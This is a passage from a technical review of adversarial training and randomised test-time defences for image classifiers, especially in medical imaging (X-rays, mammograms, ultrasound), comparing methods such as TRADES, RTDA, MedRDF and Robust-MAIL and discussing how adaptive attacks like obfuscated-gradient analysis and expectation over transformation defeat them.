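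Training on a single FGSM step takes much less computation but can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on single-step training, reports that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. At 8/255 it kept 0.00%, while its clean accuracy was still 84.89%. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure and explained that FGSM produces such a limited set of perturbations that the network can learn to resist only those. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and FGSM results could easily miss this failure.

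### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang and colleagues split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts. The model misclassifies some images even without an attack. It classifies others correctly, but they lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across.

Their illustration is a line divided into stripes of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe, so its adversarial accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Adversarial accuracy alone would favour this useless classifier. If 90% of a hospital's patients are healthy, a model that labels every patient healthy has 90% adversarial accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that training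 small networks against PGD sometimes produced such a model, which assigned every image to the same class.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the attack changes the prediction, usually as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the weight of this term. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because D and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

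On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD attack from 26.53% to 44.68% and reduced its clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising β to 5 increased accuracy under attack by only six more points and reduced clean accuracy by another five. The second term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images, and hospitals usually have far more of these than expert diagnoses.

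Mouton and colleagues found that TRADES lowered clean accuracy on medical images by 2 to 12 points. Such averages can hide larger losses in individual classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025) warn in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, which would be a serious problem if accuracy fell for a rare disease.

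### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, continuing for longer usually does not harm results on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that with adversarial training, accuracy under attack eventually starts to fall on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows accuracy under PGD at its best point and at the end of training.

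| Dataset | ε | Best (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Clean accuracy keeps improving in the meantime, so it does not reveal the problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the problem is severe at ε = 8/255 and fairly mild at ε = 2/255.

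The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping the weights from the point where accuracy under attack peaked on a separate set of images. With early stopping, plain PGD training had an error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% for TRADES, which had looked like a large advance. Rice and colleagues needed only 1,000 held-out images to find nearly the best stopping point. That is a large share of a medical dataset of a few thousand images, and the held-out images should come from patients who are not in the training set.

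Rice and colleagues also tried augmentation. Models trained to the end had errors of 48.8% with Cutout and 49.1% with Mixup, compared with 46.9% for early stopping alone. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs clearly did better, at 40.2%.

In 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to make augmentation more useful. They kept a running average of the weights, updated after each training step as

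θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ,

and used θ′ as the finished model. The table gives their results for a large network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a set of attacks similar to AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging (%) | With weight averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Padding and random cropping | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 |

Simple cropping raised accuracy by more than 11 points without weight averaging. Random transformations therefore help a model much more when it also trains on attacked images than when it trains on transformed images alone. Without weight averaging, CutMix was slightly less accurate than cropping, but with it, CutMix was three points more accurate.

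Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing snapshots of the network from different moments in training. With CutMix, three snapshots had almost the same accuracy under attack, but each made an average of 888 errors in 10,000 that the other two did not. Averaging their weights works much like taking a majority vote of their predictions. With cropping alone, the later snapshots have already overfitted and make the average worse. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, also from 2021, offers a compatible explanation. Models keep more of their robustness on new images when small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and weight averaging tends to produce such models.

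The choice of transformation matters too. Mixup, which blends whole images, gained only 0.91 points over cropping. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local patterns that a robust model needs, while CutMix preserves them inside each patch. They also found that posterisation and colour inversion reduced robustness. By this reasoning, AugMix may not combine well with adversarial training, because it blends images and uses posterisation.

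Two of their results suggest that gains would be smaller in medical imaging. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a point, because the images contain several digits and a cut can remove the one that the label refers to. Similarly, a patch cut from a chest X-ray can miss the disease. On a ResNet-18, a common size for medical classifiers, CutMix raised accuracy under attack by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, although both improved on the largest network.

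Two later papers, both from 2025, suggest that adversarial training benefits from more varied transformations and larger scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, which studies images that record many wavelengths, found that no single transformation helped much, but robustness rose steadily as the pool of transformations grew from two to eleven. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount of synthetic training data. It levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

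Adversarial training can also work at the resolution of a typical X-ray classifier. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD on 224×224 photographs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the best kept 62.3% accuracy and the weakest 42.2%. In the previous section, every model trained only on transformed ImageNet photographs fell to zero accuracy at 2/255. But the best adversarially trained model had nearly 200 million weights and was trained on far more images than most hospitals could label.

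### From AugMix to RTDA

Adversarial training does not prepare a model for every natural change, such as a new contrast setting, so Martinez-Martinez and Brown (2022), in *RobustAugMix*, combined it with AugMix. Their loss keeps AugMix's Jensen-Shannon (JS) penalty and one randomly altered copy, g(x), but replaces the second copy with an adversarial example:

L(f(x), y) + λ · JS(f(x); f(g(x)); f(x + δ*)).

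PGD finds δ* by maximising the cross-entropy. The label still applies only to the clean image, and the attacked image affects the loss only through how much the model's output for it differs from the outputs for the other two images. In an earlier test on X-rays, this method preserved clean accuracy but lost some accuracy under attack.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore changed one more term in 2025. Their method, robust training with data augmentation (RTDA), computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image:

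L(f(x + δ*), y) + λ · JS(f(x); f(g(x)); f(x + δ*)).

The table compares the method with the paper's six baselines. The paper uses "AdvL" for ordinary training with an extra loss on attacked images, and "DataAug" for ordinary training with an extra loss on contrast-shifted images.

| Method | Main cross-entropy term | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Clean | None |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | None |
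| AdvL | Clean | Cross-entropy on attacked image |
| DataAug | Clean | Cross-entropy on contrast-shifted image |
| AugMix | Clean | JS: clean, altered, altered |
| RobustAugMix | Clean | JS: clean, altered, attacked |
| RTDA | Attacked | JS: clean, altered, attacked |

Suppose a patient has a disease, and the model's probabilities for "disease" and "no disease" are (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image, (0.8, 0.2) on the altered one and (0.3, 0.7) on the attacked one. Their average M is (0.667, 0.333). The three divergences from M are

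- clean: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.667) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.333) ≈ 0.150
- altered: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.667) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.333) ≈ 0.044
- attacked: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.667) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.333) ≈ 0.280

and their mean, the JS penalty, is about 0.158. The cross-entropy is 0.105 on the clean image and 1.204 on the attacked one. With λ = 1, the total loss is therefore 0.263 for RobustAugMix and 1.362 for RTDA.

The two methods differ most when an attack succeeds completely. Suppose it drives the probability of the correct class down to 0.001 and the other two predictions stay the same. A small increase in the correct class's score on the attacked image then lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.999 per unit, but lowers the JS penalty at a rate of only 0.029, even with AugMix's usual λ of 12. RobustAugMix therefore gets a very weak training signal from the images on which the model is most confidently wrong, while RTDA gets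 a strong one. TRADES also applies the label only to the clean image, but its KL divergence still gives a strong signal here (0.899), so the weakness of RobustAugMix comes from combining a clean-image label with the JS penalty.

RTDA is close to plain adversarial training with a consistency penalty added. The model is no longer trained directly on the clean image's label, so it learns to classify that image correctly only because the penalty makes its predictions for the clean and attacked images agree. *AugRmixAT*, a related method from 2022, also trains on clean, altered and attacked images with a JS penalty, but first mixes the images within each group.

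### Tests on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained five models per method on each of three datasets. They used seven PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that ε is an L2 limit on greyscale pixels from 0 to 1, with the change spread evenly over the image.

| | Chest X-rays | Mammograms | Lung ultrasound |
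|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6,432 | 9,173 | 3,119 frames from 195 videos |
| Size in pixels | 225×225 | 1024×1024 | 255×255 |
| Diagnoses | COVID-19, pneumonia, normal | Breast cancer or not | COVID-19, pneumonia, normal |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Training ε | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Grey levels per pixel at that ε | 2.3 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

On X-rays, plain adversarial training was the most accurate method under strong attacks, 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA. RTDA did better than DataAug, AugMix and RobustAugMix, especially at high ε. None of the methods that trained on attacked images lost accuracy on clean images.

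On mammograms, RTDA beat all six other methods at every ε up to 8. At higher values, its accuracy fell below 40%, about the same as the others. Plain adversarial training was no more than five percentage points better than ordinary training at most values of ε.

On ultrasound, RTDA never outperformed plain adversarial training under attack. At the largest ε, RTDA still had more than 70% accuracy, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. That difference fits the calculation above, since the two methods' losses differ only in where they apply the label. RTDA and plain adversarial training both lost some clean accuracy. The comparison leaves out DataAug and AdvL because both overfitted.

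The ultrasound figures may be too high for every method. The dataset averages 16 frames per video, and the paper describes an 80/20 split without saying whether each patient's frames were kept together. If frames were split at random, a typical test frame would have about 12 frames from the same video in the training set. A model could then score well by recognising the patient, with or without an attack, and the test would barely reveal robust overfitting.

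To measure robustness to distribution shift, the team changed the contrast of the test images and computed the Brier score, the average of (p − y)². Here p is the predicted probability of disease, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a sick patient, a prediction of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04, and a prediction of 0.3 gives 0.49.

On high-contrast X-rays, DataAug and AugMix scored best, while ordinary training, plain adversarial training and AdvL did poorly. Only RTDA combined low scores on both clean and shifted X-rays with high accuracy under attack. On high-contrast mammograms, it came second to DataAug. For ultrasound, the team also tested low contrast and added a low-contrast copy to the JS penalty. AugMix and RobustAugMix both did better than RTDA on the shifted ultrasound images.

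These results show that RTDA can learn to tolerate a contrast change included in its training. The DataAug, AugMix, RobustAugMix and RTDA models were all trained on the same kind of contrast shift, so the test provides little evidence of how they would handle a new scanner or a blurred image. When Di Salvo and colleagues left a category of corruption out of training, the benefit of augmentation fell by more than half.

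A clinic concerned only with attacks would therefore have little reason to prefer RTDA to plain adversarial training for X-rays or ultrasound. RTDA is more attractive where image contrast also varies, provided its results hold under stronger attacks.

### Attack strength and training time

The tests used the same kind of attack as the training, with more steps, but other attacks often cause more errors. The single-step training paper reports a model with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. For the weakest of the four ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues list, the figures were 46.5% and 42.2%. Plain adversarial training led RTDA on X-rays by about as much as these gaps, so a stronger attack could change which method does better.

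Defences that use consistency penalties need especially careful testing. In 2018, Mosbach and colleagues showed that logit pairing, which penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images, can hide a model's weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. RTDA and RobustAugMix use a similar penalty. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues plan to test RTDA against more types of attack.

Such tests take a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 paper on robustness, used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images because each adversarial example took dozens of passes through the network. A 1024×1024 mammogram has 1,024 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

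Training time may also have affected the rankings. The team tuned the training settings for the ordinary model and used them for every other method. Rice and colleagues found that the choice of stopping point alone changed accuracy under attack by eight points on CIFAR-10. Augmentation slows robust overfitting, so a schedule that suited neither method may have hurt RTDA less than plain adversarial training. Choosing the best stopping point for each method, using images from separate patients, would make the comparison fairer.

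### Mammogram models beyond their training limit

Adversarial training on the mammograms used ε = 0.15, yet RTDA kept its lead up to ε = 8, more than 50 times that value. Robustness does not usually extend so far past the training limit. When Mądry and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, its accuracy dropped sharply just past that limit. The ordinary mammogram model, which was never trained on attacks, also kept its accuracy above 50% until ε reached 5, so most of the apparent robustness cannot have come from adversarial training.

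Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images make attacks harder to compute. Resolution could explain part of the result, because the same average change per pixel gives a perturbation a greater L2 length on a larger image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied photographs and found that the change needed per pixel fell as images grew, but the L2 length increased about two and a half times between 64×64 and 400×400 pixels.

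Resolution does not seem to be enough, however. An L2 length of 5 spread over a 1024×1024 mammogram averages about 1.2 grey levels per pixel. Both photograph and mammogram classifiers failed at smaller changes in the studies described earlier.

Scionis and colleagues point out that high accuracy under attack can mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. The attack here may have failed to find perturbations that exist. Twenty steps may be too few for an image with a million pixels, and a very confident two-class model can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

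The pixel scale is another possible explanation, because the paper doesn't state which scale its ε values use. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 would change each pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level on average. The models' resistance would then be unsurprising, but ordinary image files could not store such a small change.

Running PGD with more steps, several random restarts and a loss based on class scores would show whether it had stopped too early. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would be a separate check. If the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply under any of these attacks, RTDA's lead on mammograms would need to be measured again.

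## Applying random transformations when the model is used

### Averaging over altered copies

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, so a hospital usually can't apply it to a finished classifier it has bought. Test-time randomisation, at least in its simplest versions, leaves the weights unchanged. For each incoming image x, the software draws K random transformations, t₁ to t_K, classifies the K altered copies, and averages the class probabilities or takes a vote.

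The averaged score is

F(x) = (1/K) · [f(t₁(x)) + … + f(t_K(x))].

Pang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations*, do not divide this sum by K, but this does not change which diagnosis scores highest. As K grows, F(x) converges to the expected output over all the transformations, E_t[f(t(x))].

Averaging and voting can give different answers. If three copies of an X-ray get disease probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the average is 0.60 and the answer is "disease", but the majority vote is "no disease", by two to one.

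Using more randomly transformed copies of an image helps only if the adversarial perturbation fails under most of the random transformations. If the perturbation fools the model on 30% of independently transformed copies, a majority vote over five copies is wrong 16% of the time. If it fools the model on 70% of them, the vote is wrong 84% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

### Random resizing and padding

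In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299×299-pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330×330 and put it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of zeros. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They added this step to four ImageNet networks without retraining them, and tested it on 5,000 photographs that all four classified correctly. The table shows accuracy for one of the networks, Inception-v3. DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, is designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. For the last column, the attacker looked for perturbations that change the answer under 21 chosen combinations at once, and the test used only 500 photographs.

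| Attack | No defence (%) | Randomised, attacker unaware (%) | Randomised, attacker used 21 combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 grey levels | 33.2 | 65.1 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, 10 grey levels | 33.0 | 52.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 98.3 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 96.9 | 62.9 |

The attacks that had completely beaten the undefended network did the least harm to the defended one. Xie and colleagues explain that perturbations computed in many steps fit the exact network too closely to survive a change in the image. This is probably part of the reason, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also stop close to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push the image back to the correct side. A control experiment in the same paper supports the second explanation. Randomly changing only the brightness, which leaves every pixel in its place, restored accuracy under DeepFool from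 0% to 79.4%. It did almost nothing against FGSM, which always changes the image by the maximum amount allowed.

For the results in the last column, the attacker knew about the defence but prepared for only 21 of the 12,528 combinations. Even so, accuracy under FGSM was just two to four points higher with randomisation than on the combinations the attacker had prepared for.

In a 2017 competition, the team used an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image. This combination classified 92.4% of images correctly across 156 attacks and came second out of 107 entries. The adversarially trained network alone scored 77.3%.

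### Why the perturbation stops working

Shifting or resizing an attacked image also shifts or resizes the perturbation. FGSM works because the sign of every pixel change matches the sign of the gradient at that pixel. In the earlier example of a 224×224 X-ray, this agreement raised the predicted loss by 7.9. If only 60% of the signs still match after a transformation, the mismatched 40% cancel most of the effect, and the rise is about 1.6. If half match, the average rise is zero. A patch of pneumonia covers thousands of neighbouring pixels, so a slight shift affects it much less.

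Xie and colleagues tested whether shifting an image by one pixel is enough to disrupt an attack. They placed 330×330 images in a 331×331 frame, which allows only four positions, and computed perturbations that worked at three of them. At the fourth position, accuracy was 97.2% under DeepFool and 70.2% under Carlini-Wagner. Under FGSM at two grey levels, it was 39.6%, barely above the 36.4% at the attacked positions. Enlarging the image by one pixel had a bigger effect, raising accuracy under the same FGSM attack from 30.8% to 56.2%.

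This defence would fail if a model gave exactly the same output for every shifted or resized version of every image, because an attacked image would then keep its wrong answer. It needs a model whose answers stay the same when clean images are shifted or resized but change when attacked images are.

### Cropping, quilting and retraining

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried heavier alterations on ImageNet photographs. Their cropping defence cuts 30 random squares of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions. Each crop covers only 16% of the image, so on a chest X-ray many of them would miss a small nodule. Image quilting replaces each 5×5 patch of the image with one chosen at random from the ten most similar patches in a database of a million, all taken from other, clean photographs.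 Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest.

The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked photographs correctly after cropping, and 30% to 40% after either of the other two methods. The ordinary network scored 76% on clean images. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping did better partly because the network had already trained on random crops. It had never trained on quilted images, which look patchy even without an attack. Transforming an image removes some of the perturbation but also causes a distribution shift. Training on images transformed in the same way lets the network adapt to that shift, and this training greatly improved the results for all the transformations.

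However, retraining also changes the weights, so an attack computed with the old weights targets a different network. When attackers computed perturbations on the ordinary network, with an L2 norm about 6% of the image's, the retrained quilting model classified 64% to 66% of images correctly. When they computed the perturbations on the retrained network, still without the quilting step, accuracy was only 31% to 40%. Much of the apparent protection had therefore come from the attacker's outdated weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later circumvented the defences by including the transformations in the attack.

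In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence that chains many weak transformations together. The software picks k of n transformations, applies them in random order and draws the strength of each at random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as n!/(n−k)!, so choosing five out of ten allows 30,240, not counting the different strengths. In a supplement to the paper, Raff (2019) suggests that the defence works because an attacker often can't find one perturbation that suits so many combinations.

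Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. A summary published by NVIDIA gives the accuracy as 57.1%, which implies that the earlier method scored about 2.4%. This is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's first five guesses, so every answer would count as correct on a diagnostic task with three classes. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) later found that the original test had used an ineffective attack.

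Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, list the Barrage among the defences that require retraining, but Xie and colleagues' networks handled slight resizing without it. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, got high accuracy from two noise-based methods without transforming the training images, although attackers with full knowledge defeated both. Whether a model needs retraining depends on how much the altered images differ from its training images.

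### MedRDF

Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, object that random resizing and compression can erase lesions only a few pixels wide. They also wanted to defend diagnostic models already in use without retraining them. Their software makes 10,000 copies of each image, adds random noise to every copy, filters the noise out and takes a vote among the resulting diagnoses.

The filter is necessary because some networks can't classify noisy images. Adding noise to clean images reduced one X-ray classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 28.2%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three diagnoses.

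The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays (COVID-19, viral pneumonia or normal) and on 28×28 images of skin lesions in seven classes. The attack is PGD with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. The noise is salt-and-pepper, which turns random pixels black or white, and the filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

| Procedure | X-rays, clean (%) | X-rays, PGD (%) | Skin, clean (%) | Skin, PGD (%) |
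|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.4 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| Filter only | 94.4 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 4.0 |
| Noise and vote | 65.4 | 21.2 | 68.5 | 8.3 |
| Noise, filter and vote | 91.2 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 64.1 |

The full procedure also kept 90.4% accuracy on X-rays under the Carlini-Wagner attack and about 87% under two black-box attacks.

The attack in the X-ray test evidently did not take the noise, filter and vote into account, which makes the result less remarkable. In another X-ray test, with stronger noise, Xu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the underlying ResNet-50, and the defended model's accuracy rose from 77.4% on clean images to 89.4% at ε = 16/255. Accuracy that rises with ε is a sign of a weak attack, as in Ghamizi and colleagues' X-ray tests.

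The skin result is weak for a different reason. A program that always answered "mole" would score about as well as the defended model, because about 67% of the images in the collection show ordinary moles.

The objection to resizing also applies to the median filter. A filter that takes the median of 3×3 pixels completely removes a bright speck of 2×2 pixels, because the speck never fills more than four of the nine positions.

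MedRDF gives no diagnosis when the vote is too close. It applies a binomial test to the two leading diagnoses at a significance level of 0.001. If they share all 10,000 votes, a split of 5,165 to 4,835 is enough for a diagnosis. The test limits the chance that a different set of random draws would have produced another winner, but it does not show whether the winner is correct. Randomised smoothing, the method that inspired MedRDF, adds a proof that the winner stays the same for all images within a certain distance of the original.

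Xu and colleagues also give doctors a confidence score. It is the winning diagnosis's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, multiplied by the number of possible diagnoses. With three diagnoses and a vote split of 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000, the score is 1.5. They suggest that a doctor re-examine any case that scores below 1. An attack that fools the model on most draws would still get a high score.

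### Robust-MAIL

In *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (February 2026) put the randomness inside the network instead of altering the image. Their model, Robust-MAIL, is designed to combine several types of medical image. Some of the filters in its layers are random projections, which contain random numbers instead of learned weights. The model also adds random noise, with a learned strength, to its attention maps, which set how much weight each part of the image gets. It draws new random values for both the filters and the noise when it is used.

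Dhar and colleagues use adversarial training and train the other weights with random filters and noise in place, so that these weights work with whatever filters the software draws. The table gives the model's accuracy under white-box PGD and under AutoAttack, both at ε = 4/255. The AutoAttack perturbations came from a different network, a ResNet-101.

| Images | PGD (%) | Transferred AutoAttack (%) |
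|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tuberculosis | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Blood cells, leukaemia | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Skin lesions | 65.6 | 78.6 |
| Mammograms | 54.3 | 70.5 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 45.7 | 58.3 |
| CT slices (OrganAMNIST) | 44.2 | 55.6 |

Under PGD, Robust-MAIL beat the best of six rival defences by two to five points on every dataset. On skin lesions, the full model scored 65.6%, a version with only the attention noise scored 48.3%, and a version without the random parts scored 0%. The version that scored 0% probably had no adversarial training either, since that training normally leaves a model with some accuracy at this limit. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

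Robust-MAIL's 45.7% accuracy under PGD is not obviously an improvement over adversarial training alone. Mouton and colleagues' earlier adversarially trained model, which had no random parts, kept 57.45% accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack at the same ε. The comparison is rough because the earlier model used smaller images, 32×32 pixels instead of 128×128, which probably made it harder to attack.

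The PGD settings were also unusual. Each step changed a pixel by 10/255, two and a half times the total limit, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its allowed range. The attack could never try the values in between, and being able to try them is PGD's main advantage over FGSM. Dhar and colleagues computed each perturbation with one draw of the random parts and tested it with another. The results therefore show how well a perturbation computed on one draw works on a new one. Such a perturbation is easier to defend against than one computed to work on many draws.

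### Thyroid nodules in ultrasound

The most detailed recent medical test is in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026). In segmentation, a model outlines a structure, here a thyroid nodule, instead of naming a disease. Dietrich and McShannon trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on video clips of 140 nodules and tested it on one frame from each of 31 others, with no patient in both groups. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

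Both of their attacks exploit how ultrasound images look. The speckle attack strengthens the image's natural grain, mainly near the edge of the nodule. The frequency attack splits the image into waves of different widths and randomly shifts those of medium width, which contain much of the tissue texture. Each attack could query the model 500 times per image and kept the version of the image that lowered Dice most. The search compared the model's outline with the radiologist's, which a real attacker would rarely have.

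Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences:

- Randomised preprocessing makes five copies, resizes each by up to 10% either way, blurs it by a random amount and averages the results.
- Fixed denoising applies the same blur and median filter to every image.
- The random ensemble also makes five copies, adds small shifts, noise and brightness changes, and gives more weight to pixels on which the copies agree.

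| Defence | Dice, no attack | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.758 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed denoising | 0.757 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random ensemble | 0.761 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The speckle attack lowered Dice from 0.76 to 0.47. Before rounding, randomised preprocessing raised Dice under attack by about 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14), fixed denoising by about 0.10 (0.06 to 0.15) and the random ensemble by about 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12). All three gains were statistically significant, but each recovered at most about a third of the loss. SimBA, a general-purpose attack, lowered Dice by only 0.01 with the same number of queries.

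No defence produced a significant gain against the frequency attack. The models marked more of the nodule but also more healthy tissue, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains as small as those it measured, so Dietrich and McShannon rightly call this result inconclusive.

In the study, fixed denoising did at least as well as the random defences against the speckle attack, and it needed one pass through the network instead of five. Both random defences also blur the image, so blurring may explain most of their benefit. The results give no evidence that randomness added to that benefit.

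Dietrich and McShannon did not test an attacker who adapts to the defences. They computed the attacked images once, against the undefended model, and gave the same images to each defence. The perturbations were also large for this field. The speckle attack changed some pixels by as much as 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 69 grey levels. The team used a similarity formula to judge how visible the perturbations were and did not ask sonographers or radiologists to look at the images.

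### Costs

Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. MedRDF took 0.1 seconds per X-ray with 100 copies, 3.8 seconds with 10,000 and 87.6 seconds with 100,000. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack only from 89.2% to 90.4%. The transformation itself can also be slow. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that total variance minimisation requires solving a new optimisation problem for every image.

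The loss of clean accuracy depends on how heavily the software alters the image. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points with Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding, and by 3 to 5 points with MedRDF on the ResNet-18. It fell by 6 to 11 points with Guo and colleagues' three main methods, even after retraining. In a clinic, these losses affect every patient, even if no one attacks the system.

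Results are least repeatable in borderline cases. Suppose a patient's predicted disease probability averages 0.55 over all possible transformations and varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If a technician submits the same scan twice, the two results will differ about 41% of the time with 5 copies, 16% of the time with 30, and almost never with 10,000.

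A hospital could store the random numbers used for each scan so that it can reproduce a diagnosis later. Reusing the same numbers for every scan would be simpler, but it would make the defence a fixed transformation, and an attacker who learned the numbers could compute gradients through it.

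## How adaptive attackers defeat random transformations

An attacker only needs to know the range a defence draws its random numbers from, not which numbers it will draw. The attacker can then run the same random transformation many times and look for one perturbation that works on most draws. Researchers have attacked random resizing, image quilting and the Barrage of Random Transforms this way. Their experiments used photographs, so the exact figures may not carry over to X-rays or scans, but the methods work on any image classifier.

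### Obfuscated gradients

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail for two reasons. The defence may have removed most of the harmful perturbations, or it may have left them in place and spoiled the gradient that leads to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the spoiled kind obfuscated gradients and describe three causes:

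- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because a step in the defence is not smooth. If the software rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defence passes the image through a network many times in a row.

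Image quilting shatters the gradient by swapping patches and also makes it stochastic by choosing the patches at random.

When an attack fails for technical reasons, the test results often show it. Many-step attacks should do at least as well as one-step attacks, and white-box attacks at least as well as black-box ones. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Accuracy should fall as ε grows, and reach zero once the attacker can change the image without limit. A result that breaks any of these rules suggests such a failure.

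Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, propose a more direct check for defences without random parts. They test a grid of points in a small slice of the space around an image and see whether PGD finds the same errors. On an undefended classifier, one run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable. On a classifier defended by k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, one run found 63% and the grid search found 95%, because the adversarial examples were still there but the gradient no longer led to them reliably.

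Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. The attacker looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all the transformations the defence might apply:

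max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)].

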